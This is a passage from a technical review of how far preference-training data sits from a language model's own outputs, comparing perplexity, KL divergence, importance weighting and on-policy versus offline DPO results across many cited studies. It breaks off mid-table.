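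where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $|y|$ gives the log-probability per token. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the policy is choosing among at each position. A 100-token response with a total of −100 has an average of −1 and a perplexity of 2.7. With a total of −300, the perplexity is 20.

High perplexity doesn't reliably show that a response is far from the policy. Total log-probability is unsuitable as a measure of distance because every extra token lowers it. Perplexity uses the average per token, but this still depends somewhat on length because text becomes more predictable as the context grows. Perplexity would have a more basic problem even if all responses had the same length.

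### The missing half of the KL divergence

The KL divergence from the data to the policy has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\log \mu(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

The policy's probabilities give only the second part. The first part depends on how varied the source's responses are, and calculating it requires the source's probabilities.

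Suppose dataset A comes from a source that gives varied answers. Its responses have an average log-probability of −120 under the policy and −110 under the source, so the KL divergence is 10. Dataset B comes from a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. Its responses average −80 under the policy and −20 under that model, so the KL divergence is 60. B has lower perplexity under the policy but is much farther from it.

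Perplexity can show which of two policies is closer to a given dataset. The dataset's entropy is the same for both policies and cancels, so the policy with the higher average total log-probability has the lower KL(data ‖ policy). A developer can therefore use perplexity to check whether fine-tuning on a dataset brought the policy closer to it, but not to decide which of two datasets is closer to the policy.

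If a single open model wrote the responses, the developer can score each one under both that model and the policy. Averaging the log-ratio, $\log \mu(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$, over the dataset then gives the KL divergence. This would be possible for the Qwen3-32B responses in the Olmo 3 data if the developer knows the system prompt and sampling settings, which also affect $\mu$. Where the source's probabilities aren't available, as with GPT-4 or human writers, a classifier can estimate the ratio from samples, with the limits described earlier.

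### Why a probable response can be untypical

Suppose that 100-token responses sampled from the policy typically have a log-probability of about −100, while a bland response of the same length, made of stock phrases, has one of −30. The bland response is $e^{70}$ times as probable as a typical sample, yet the policy would write it only about once in ten trillion attempts. The policy mostly produces typical samples because there are around $e^{100}$ of them. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a real sequence will usually have about 60 heads.

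A dataset of such bland responses would have a perplexity of 1.35, against 2.7 for the policy's own samples. Ranking datasets by perplexity would therefore place it closer to the policy than the policy's own samples.

The developer can fix this by comparing each response's score with the spread of scores on the policy's own samples. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10, the bland response is seven standard deviations above the mean and a response that scores −170 is seven below, so both are unlike what the policy writes. With 99 policy samples per prompt, the developer can also rank the dataset's response among them. If the data is on-policy, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. Ranks would cluster at the high-scoring end if the data is bland and at the low-scoring end if it is unfamiliar to the policy.

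The policy's log-probabilities can serve as a feature in a two-sample test that compares the dataset's responses with the policy's own samples. Any difference between the two distributions of scores gives a lower bound on total variation. For example, if 80% of the dataset's responses score below a level that only 5% of the policy's samples fall below, total variation is at least 0.75. But matching scores don't show that the data is on-policy. Suppose the policy recommends tea half the time and coffee half the time, with the same spread of scores for each. A dataset drawn only from the policy's tea recommendations would have matching scores but a total variation of 0.5.

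*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses a simple version of this comparison. Its policies generate speech as a sequence of tokens, and its chosen responses come from human recordings or a stronger speech model. For each chosen response, Vu and colleagues compute the gap $g$, the log-probability per token of one sample from the policy minus that of the chosen response, and convert it to a score of $\min(1, e^{-g})$. In the example above, the bland response has $g = 0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Vu and colleagues point out that the score doesn't measure distributional distance and that a score of 1 doesn't establish that a response is on-policy.

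In the same paper, a rise in the probability of the expert speech was also a poor guide to whether training had worked. After DPO on synthetic expert speech, one policy's log-probability for that speech fell by 0.318 per token, but the policy's word error rate improved from 3.87% to 3.27%. In another run, which used human recordings and a staged training procedure, the log-probability of the expert speech rose by 0.102 per token, but the word error rate stayed at 9.50% on one test set and rose from 4.27% to 4.87% on the other.

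### What a preference margin measures

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model's probabilities to argue that off-policy preference data is hard to learn from. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to hallucinate less when answering questions about images. Their off-policy data was RLHF-V, in which people corrected a model's responses. They compared it with two sets of pairs in which LLaVA wrote both responses. In the "focus" pairs, LLaVA wrote the chosen response after seeing an extra close-up of the relevant part of the image, and the rejected response after seeing the image with that part erased. In the "robustness" pairs, it wrote the chosen response from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy copy.

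The researchers scored each set by Implicit Preference Strength (IPS):

| Data | Average IPS | Standard deviation | Share of pairs below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V (off-policy) | −58.52 | 147.08 | 68.3% |
| Focus pairs (on-policy) | 12.35 | 25.61 | 8.5% |
| Robustness pairs (on-policy) | 45.58 | 60.56 | 44.2% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the large negative average as a severe gap between the RLHF-V data and the policy. They cite earlier work for IPS instead of giving a formula. The closest definition in their paper is a margin that they use to filter pairs, and which they say quantifies the reference model's preference strength:

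$$M = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

If IPS is this margin, it measures which response the policy already makes more likely and by how much, not how far the pair is from the policy. Two responses that both score −100 have a margin of zero, as do two that both score −500, although the second pair may be far from anything the policy generates. Two samples from the policy that score −90 and −110 have a margin of +20 or −20, depending on which one the labeller prefers. If the labels were unrelated to the policy's probabilities, the margin would average zero across on-policy pairs.

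The table shows the same problem. One model wrote both on-policy sets, yet their average margins differ by 33, and 44.2% of the robustness pairs have negative margins. A negative margin is still useful because it means DPO would have to reverse the policy's current ranking of the two responses. But it measures the difference between those responses rather than their distance from the policy.

The margin also depends on length. Before filtering, the self-written pairs had an average perplexity of 1.76 for chosen responses and 1.79 for rejected ones, a difference of only 0.017 in log-probability per token. Over 100 tokens that adds up to 1.7, far less than 12 or 46. If IPS uses totals, its positive averages probably come mostly from rejected responses being longer. At a perplexity of about 1.8, each extra token lowers the total by nearly 0.6, so 80 extra tokens in the rejected response would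 be enough to produce a margin of 46. Likewise, if corrections made the chosen responses 100 tokens longer, that alone could produce a margin close to the RLHF-V average.

Zhang and colleagues define a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference policy is above some small constant. This definition has the same flaw as perplexity. With a constant of $10^{-20}$, the bland response in the earlier example would count as on-policy, but the policy's typical samples would not.

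IPS didn't predict the results of training either. On the AMBER benchmark, 36.4% of the original model's responses contained hallucinations. DPO on RLHF-V lowered this to 34.5%, and the full P2-DPO method, which uses both self-written sets and an extra loss term, lowered it to 26.7%. But standard DPO on the robustness pairs alone gave 34.7%, about the same as RLHF-V, even though those pairs had an average IPS more than 100 points higher. In the experiment that gave 34.7%, the paper reports 29.3% for the full method instead of 26.7%, so differences of one or two points mean little.

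### WPO: weighting pairs by their probability

A developer can also use the policy's probabilities to change how much each pair counts in training. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO* (weighted preference optimization), start from a thought experiment:

1. Take a prompt from the dataset and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. If the dataset contains exactly that pair, keep it with the dataset's label. Otherwise throw it away.
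3. Repeat this forever, and run DPO on the pairs that remain.

If the pairs were sampled from the policy, each would appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$. Weighting each pair's DPO loss by this product has the same effect, so the sampling is unnecessary. The developer recomputes the weights as the policy changes but treats them as constants when calculating the gradient, so that training can't lower the loss just by shrinking them.

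The table shows four pairs in which every response has 100 tokens. Raw products are useless in practice, so the last column uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $e^{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|}$, in place of the probability of the whole response.

| Total log-probability of both responses | Share of raw weight | Share of per-token weight |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 99.995% | 33% |
| −210 | 0.005% | 30% |
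| −230 | almost 0 | 25% |
| −300 | almost 0 | 12% |

With raw weights, training would use one pair in four, even though the second pair's tokens are only about 5% less probable on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the per-token version. That version keeps the order of the pairs but no longer matches the thought experiment, so it is a rule of thumb.

One more adjustment deals with confidence. A policy is surer of its words on some prompts than on others, so even its own samples would get unequal weights. To correct this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position:

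$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.38. A response sampled from such a policy would typically have a weight of about 0.94. If ten tokens were equally likely, the weight would be exactly 1. Confident and unconfident samples thus end up with similar weights. But a response that always uses the most probable of the three tokens gets 1.32, more than a typical sample. WPO therefore favours probable responses over typical ones, and the bland response would get extra weight.

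Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs. Mistral-7B went from 9.5% before training to 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 26.0% to 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. On Mistral, WPO reached 22.0% without the correction for confidence and 23.0% with a simpler correction that divides by the probability of the most likely token.

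They then tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both, while using the chosen response's weight did worse than plain DPO in most settings. Both versions make updates smaller, so smaller updates alone probably don't explain why WPO helps. The result fits the view that lowering the probability of text the policy never generates achieves little. Response quality could also play a part. UltraFeedback's pool includes weak models such as Pythia, and if the policy assigns their responses low probability, WPO gives less weight to pairs in which the rejected answer was easy to beat.

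The gains didn't extend to every task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's accuracy was 75.8% before training, 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. In the speech experiments by Vu and colleagues, WPO's performance relative to DPO depended on the model. After direct training on human recordings, without the staged procedure, one model's word error rate on the LibriTTS test set rose from 3.87% to 4.81% with WPO and 4.59% with DPO. The other model's rose from 9.50% to 13.03% with WPO and 18.12% with DPO. After direct training on synthetic expert speech, the two methods' error rates on that test set were within 0.1 percentage points of each other for both models.

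### Importance sampling

WPO's weights use the policy's probabilities but not the source's. Importance sampling uses both, and in principle it converts an average over the data into an average over the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

Here $f$ could be any quantity of interest, such as a loss. The identity is exact as long as the data can include every response that the policy might write. The difficulty is that the weight for a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey, give the formula for $T$ tokens whose ratios are independent and identically distributed:

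$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = (1 + \chi^2)^T$$

where $w$ is the weight of the whole response and $\chi^2$ is the variance of a single token's ratio. Since the average weight is 1, $n$ weighted examples are worth roughly $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ equally weighted ones. This is the effective sample size. A preference pair with two responses of 200 tokens has $T = 400$. The table applies the formula to 60,000 such pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, and gives a pair of coins that differ by the same amount as the two sources do on each token.

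| $\chi^2$ per token | Chance of heads, data and policy | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% and 51.6% | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 50% and 55% | 1,100 |
| 0.02 | 50% and 57% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 50% and 61% | about 1 |

Chen and colleagues also note that the number of samples needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with the KL divergence. In the image experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO moved the 7B model by a KL divergence of 0.039 per token. Over 100 tokens that is 3.9, which requires about $e^{3.9}$, or 50, samples. Fine-tuning had moved the model by 0.276 per token, which requires about a trillion samples over the same length. Importance sampling can therefore correct for a policy that has drifted slightly from its starting point, but it is impractical for long responses from a very different model.

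*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses importance sampling to correct for the policy's drift from the reference policy during training. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\rho_\theta(y_c)\,\rho_\theta(y_r)$, the product of the two responses' probability ratios between the current and reference policies. This assumes that the reference policy generated the responses. Every weight is 1 at the start of training, regardless of where the responses came from, so the method doesn't correct for any initial gap between the data and the policy.

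The motivation for the weighting is the KL penalty. Near the start of training, part of the DPO loss is proportional to the squared difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, this part pushes the policy back towards the reference in the same direction as a KL penalty would. Once the policy has moved, the push from old responses no longer matches that direction, and weighting restores the match. In a small example with four possible actions, the unweighted push could point away from the KL penalty's direction when $\beta$ was low.

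Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to control the variance, and the best cap in their tests was about 2.7. The cap keeps a few pairs from dominating but introduces some bias, and it does not stop weights from shrinking. In the blue-sky example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same DPO loss but a weight of $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. Since DPO often makes both responses less probable, the weights tend to fall during training until most pairs have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues observed this and describe it as a form of early stopping.

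That may explain much of the benefit. On a summarization task with $\beta = 0.01$, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version held its performance, at a much lower KL divergence from the reference. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's response to the dataset's chosen one 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. With UltraFeedback, the weighted version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.3%, against 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for the method of Huang and colleagues, which penalizes large probability ratios without reweighting.

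Weighting only changes how much each response in a dataset counts during training, so it can't add responses the dataset lacks. Sampling from the policy can add them, and several groups have tested how much this helps by training the same method on existing data and on newly sampled responses.

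## What happens when one method is trained on both kinds of data?

Training on fresh samples usually gives better results than training on a fixed dataset, even if the dataset starts out close to the policy. The most thorough early evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models with the same loss on both kinds of data. Their models were small by current standards, but most later experiments on larger models gave similar results.

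They used four tasks: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. To have a known standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, relabelled every pair with it, and treated its labels as correct. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a "proxy" preference model of the same size as the policy first learned from those pairs, then labelled two new responses from the policy to each prompt.

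Both kinds of run minimized the IPO loss, which for one pair is

$$\Big(\beta\big(\log\rho_\theta(y_c) - \log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Unlike DPO, IPO aims for a fixed difference between the log-ratios, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$.

The comparison favoured offline training in two ways. The offline labels came directly from the golden model, while the online labels came from an imperfect imitation of it. The researchers also tried many combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and training length offline, but only one configuration online, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task.

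A policy that trains for longer usually moves further from its starting point, so the study plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT policy. The win rate was the share of prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's response to that of a fixed, strong baseline. In both online and offline runs, the win rate first rose, then fell as the policy began to exploit flaws in the proxy or the dataset. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four tasks, with the largest advantage on summarization and helpfulness.

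A large starting gap can't explain this, because the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on both the chosen and the rejected responses from all four datasets. They treat the original pairs as roughly equivalent to samples from that policy.

### The same examples in a different order

Tang and colleagues also saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (4,000 steps of 32 pairs each). An offline run on these pairs in their original order starts from the same policy and makes the same updates, so it should end in the same place, and it did, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again. On most tasks this worked little better than training on the original dataset, but on Chatbot Arena it came much closer to the online result.

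Performance stayed about the same up to a certain level of shuffling and then dropped, so the data doesn't have to match the current policy exactly.

The ordered and shuffled sets contain exactly the same pairs. A classifier, MMD with any kernel, and the average log-probability under the starting policy would all give them the same score, because none of these depends on order. A single distance from the starting policy therefore can't predict which set will work better, because it doesn't measure how the gap changes as the policy is trained.

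For example, suppose the share of the policy's responses that contain a list rises steadily from 20% to 80% during an online run. Over the whole run, half of the saved responses contain lists, so on this feature the total variation distance from the starting policy is 0.3, in any order. But in the original order, each batch matches the policy that trains on it. After shuffling, about half of the responses in every batch have lists, which is too many for the early policy and too few for the late one. To capture this, a developer would have to average the current gap over the $T$ steps of training:

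$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\mu_t, \pi_t)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of the responses in batch $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the policy at that step. The table assumes that the policy would follow the same path on each dataset.

| Data | Distance from starting policy | Average distance from current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Online data, original order | 0.3 | 0 |
| Online data, shuffled | 0.3 | 0.15 |
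| Samples from the starting policy | 0 | 0.3 |

Here the starting gap ranks the data in the wrong order, putting samples from the starting policy first. The average current gap puts the online data first, but it is unknown before training. It also doesn't fully explain the results, because it ranks the shuffled data above samples from the starting policy, yet on most tasks the shuffled data had little advantage over the original pairs.

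### Which fixed datasets worked best

The same study compared several fixed datasets to find out which property matters most. The researchers took responses from the SFT policy and from an online run after 800 and 4,000 steps, and the golden model labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy? | Response quality | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
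| Original dataset | both sides | lowest | among the best |
| SFT policy and step 800 | one side | medium | among the best |
| Steps 800 and 4,000 | neither side | high | poor |
| Step 4,000 for both | neither side | highest | barely better than the SFT policy |

Training on the best responses gave the worst or nearly the worst results. The policy at step 4,000 had a very high win rate, but a policy trained offline on its responses hardly improved. A larger difference between the two sides of a pair didn't help either, as the pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 show. In both successful datasets, at least one side came from the starting policy or something close to it.

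Closeness to the starting policy and coverage change together in this experiment, so it can't separate their effects, though Tang and colleagues conclude that closeness is what helps. If half of the responses come from the SFT policy, the coverage ratio for that policy is at most 2 and total variation is at most 0.5. Without those responses, both could be much higher. The shuffling experiment shows that coverage can't fully explain the online advantage, but it doesn't show whether closeness or coverage matters among fixed datasets.

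The results also depend on the loss. With a "Best-of-2" loss, which imitates the chosen response and ignores the rejected one, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training over the range of KL divergence the runs reached. Offline training on the original data still did worse, except on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that with IPO, part of the harm from shuffling comes from lowering the probability of rejected responses that the policy no longer generates or doesn't generate yet.

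Larger policies were less sensitive to order. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and shuffled data shrank considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the original dataset shrank more slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would ever close.

### Better at judging, worse at writing

A policy trained with IPO or DPO is also a classifier that ranks the response with the higher log-ratio as better. Tang and colleagues checked how often these rankings agreed with the golden model's on the original pairs. The offline policies agreed 60–70% of the time and the online policies slightly less than half the time, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

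One reason is that an online policy never trains on the same pairs for long enough to learn to rank them. When its preferences improve on one batch, its outputs change, and so does the next batch. An offline policy sees the same distribution throughout and can lower its loss by learning to rank those pairs, whether or not this changes what it writes. The share of training pairs that a policy ranks correctly is therefore a poor guide to how well training is going.

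Separate preference models were better classifiers, with 70–90% accuracy on their training data. This fits Swamy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data, which may be why online training also eventually got worse.

### It depends where the good responses are

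Tajwar and colleagues, also in 2024, studied when fresh samples matter. They created tasks where the true reward depended only on length, so the best response was known. In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data, so the policy already produced many good responses.

They trained with PPO on mini-batches of 64 but varied the number of responses sampled, from 64 to 256, before refreshing the sampling policy. With larger samples, later updates used older responses. Using older responses slowed learning and gave worse results when shorter responses were better, but made little difference when responses of average length were best.

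In a third task, the reward again favoured short responses, but the researchers also cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to random, mostly short lengths. This put the data far from the reference policy, though it included the kind of response the reward favoured. Frequent sampling helped here too. In both tasks that favoured short responses, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO or PPO, while in the average-length task all the methods did about equally well.

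So a developer needs to know both how far the data is from the policy and how far the policy must move. Even a fixed dataset can be enough if good responses are already common, but if they are rare, training must change the policy a lot, and samples from the starting policy soon become outdated. Length is an unusually simple reward, but frequent sampling also helped on AlpacaFarm, a set of realistic instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and two other training methods.

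Using each response for several updates is different from using old responses once. In the short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because it filters outdated responses. A method that imitated the best of several samples, with no such filter, did better with two updates than with one but worse with many, because repeatedly imitating old samples pulled the policy back towards an earlier version.

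### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that this damages the policy and that on-policy data reduces the damage. They start from the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, whose sizes have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_r)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_c)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)}$$

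As the rejected response becomes less likely, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to its probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, and that probability shifts to responses outside the dataset. On-policy data should delay this because rejected responses start with a higher probability.

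The argument is weaker than it looks. If the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the ratio is 100, but only because 0.001 is small. Training acts on log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to those are equal in size, $\beta w$ on each side, where $w$ is the weight from the gradient formula given earlier. In the paper's own appendix, gradients for individual tokens are also of similar size on both sides.

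Its experiments are more informative. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B with DPO on mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources. The chosen response was either the best of the model's own eight attempts, as judged by GPT-4, or the dataset's written solution. The rejected response was either the worst of those eight attempts or an answer from a weaker Qwen 7B model. The table shows the percentage of test answers that got full marks and the change in average log-probability per token.

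| Chosen and rejected responses | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math | Change for chosen | Change for rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Own and own | 29.9 | 80.2 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset and own | 29.2 | 72.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Own and Qwen | 28.2 | 74.8 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset and Qwen | 28.6 | 80.2 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The on-policy pairs did best or tied for best on both tests, but the results differ clearly only on SuperCLUE-Math. There, the fully off-policy pairs tied with the on-policy pairs, while the two mixed sets made the model worse. Distance from the policy doesn't explain that order. The cause may instead be the difference between the two responses in a pair. When the model wrote only one of them, DPO may teach it to prefer or avoid its own style, regardless of correctness.

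The chosen response became less likely during training only with the on-policy pairs, which worked best, so a drop in its log-probability is not necessarily a sign of damage. Two responses from the same model share many words and phrases, so making the rejected one less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too.

Yan and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter version, where the pattern looks much stronger. Full marks on SuperCLUE-Math rose from 46.3% to 52.8% with the "on-policy" pairs but fell to 39.5% with the fully off-policy ones. The 33B model had written the "on-policy" responses, because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. The researchers argue that the two models have nearly the same distribution, but this is doubtful because Sun and colleagues' classifiers could tell apart Qwen models of different sizes. The gain may partly come from the stronger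 model's better answers.

Other results link falling likelihoods to the difference between the two responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both responses less likely when they trained a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the two responses, the chosen one became more likely. They attribute the increase to the larger model and the greater difference within pairs. Tang and colleagues found that the original dataset's chosen responses became less likely in every run, including the successful online ones, though the drop was steepest offline.

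Where the lost probability goes matters more. If it goes to a bad kind of response that the dataset lacks, as in the earlier three-response counterexample, only an online policy will produce such responses during training, so that the preference model can give them low scores.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The cleanest comparison on a more recent model is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study at Meta by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the responses. In the offline runs, they never updated the copy, so all the responses came from the starting model and the gap between the data and the policy was zero when training began. They updated the copy after every step in the fully online runs, and after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in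 the "semi-online" runs.

They used a mathematics task, in which a program checked the final answers, and a chat task, in which a reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above the group's average. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, along with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

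| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, update every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

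Offline DPO helped on every test, but the gains from online DPO were about twice as large or more. Semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO, which is consistent with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. On mathematics, samples up to 100 steps old were still good enough.

All the offline responses came from the starting model, so a two-sample test before training would have found no gap. The disadvantage of offline data arose entirely after training began. But the age of the samples wasn't always the only difference between runs, because in some of them Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy along with the generator, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point. Unlike the 2024 study, they didn't compare the runs at equal KL divergence, and they acknowledge that the chat model may have exploited the reward model's tendency to score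 long responses higher.

A small experiment in another field shows that more data from the starting model can't replace new samples. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) trained a protein-structure model with DPO on 100, 500 or 1,000 scored samples. With 1,000 samples, online DPO reached an average score of 0.71 for similarity to the correct structure, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at all three sample sizes. The result is for a single protein, with five repeats.

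One exception is *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages. Offline DPO on the model's own responses improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the biases of an external reward model, which offline training uses only once, to label a fixed set. That can happen, but it can't be the general rule, because online training won by a wide margin in the chat experiment at Meta, which also used an external reward model. The online policy in *CroCo* barely changed, so its training settings may also have been unsuitable.

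Developers now sometimes use both kinds of data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models from Swiss universities. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on online pairs only, and the 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of offline and online pairs. DPO raised their average scores on the developers' own benchmarks by 5.5 and 5.9 points, respectively.

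### How old can samples be?

Many developers now generate responses on one group of machines while another group updates the policy. This saves time, but the responses always come from a version of the policy that is some number of updates old. Most studies of this staleness use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the labels stay reliable as the policy changes.

Standard methods get worse as samples age. *BAPO* (2025, unrelated to *BPO*) finds that with staler data, GRPO becomes less stable and the policy's outputs lose variety faster. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO collapsed completely when samples were 32 updates old. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with three algorithms, and average accuracy fell for all three when updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16. The paper's own check still accepted 80–95% of tokens as on-policy. At 90%,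 a 300-token response would contain about 30 tokens that failed the check, so a small gap per token can still affect most long responses.

Newer methods tolerate much older samples. With samples 16 updates old, the correction proposed in *GAC* brought Qwen3-8B to 53.7% average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for fully on-policy training. Other corrections fell 4–5 points short. *COPC* (2026) reports similar results on a mathematics competition whether samples were 8 or 64 updates old, with steps about 1.7 times as fast as in synchronized training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) finds that an off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on mathematics and code.

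Old samples therefore still contain useful information, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines why standard methods fail to use it. GRPO limits updates on tokens whose probability has changed by more than about 20% since sampling. Many tokens in old samples exceed this limit, so learning slows. Widening the range to between zero and five times the original probability restored fast early learning but also allowed harmful updates. The paper traces the harm to updates that lower the probability of responses the current policy has almost stopped producing.

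That fits two earlier results. Shuffled data did little harm when the loss ignored rejected responses, and WPO gained most from giving less weight to pairs whose rejected response was improbable. But training the model to make some responses less likely isn't the only problem, because old samples also slowed the imitation method that Tajwar and colleagues tested, which only trains the model to make responses more likely.

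The number of updates is a crude measure of staleness, because a policy moves further in 16 large updates than in 16 small ones. At Meta, samples up to 100 steps old worked well for mathematics, but training on chat with the same interval was unstable. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, also concludes that the effect of staleness depends on the workload and has to be found through trial runs. In one of its tests, accepting older samples cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, so training can be faster overall even if the policy improves slightly less with each step.

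Here the samples come from an earlier copy of the policy, so a developer has both sets of probabilities and can measure the distance directly, using both KL divergence and effective sample size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients. Lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell, together with a second correction, kept training stable on samples up to 128 steps old.

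In most of these experiments, the older responses came from earlier versions of the policy, so they were rarely better than what the current version could write. Responses from a stronger model may be good enough to make up for their distance from the policy.

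## When does data from other models work as well or better?

Another model may write better responses than the policy does. In several experiments, such responses were good enough to offset or outweigh the disadvantage of being far from the policy. Fairly poor responses from other models can also work well, as long as one response in each pair is clearly better than the other. These results don't show that distance is harmless, because every comparison also changed something besides distance.

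### Responses from a stronger model

Whether a strong model is a better source of preference data than the policy itself can depend on the policy. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts. They sampled five responses to each prompt, either from the policy or from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses in a pair.

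Qwen's responses worked better for Mistral-Base, a 7B model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but little other post-training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 ended up well above the rate it reached with its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already gone through more post-training, did better with their own:

| Training data | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gemma, Arena-Hard |
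|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
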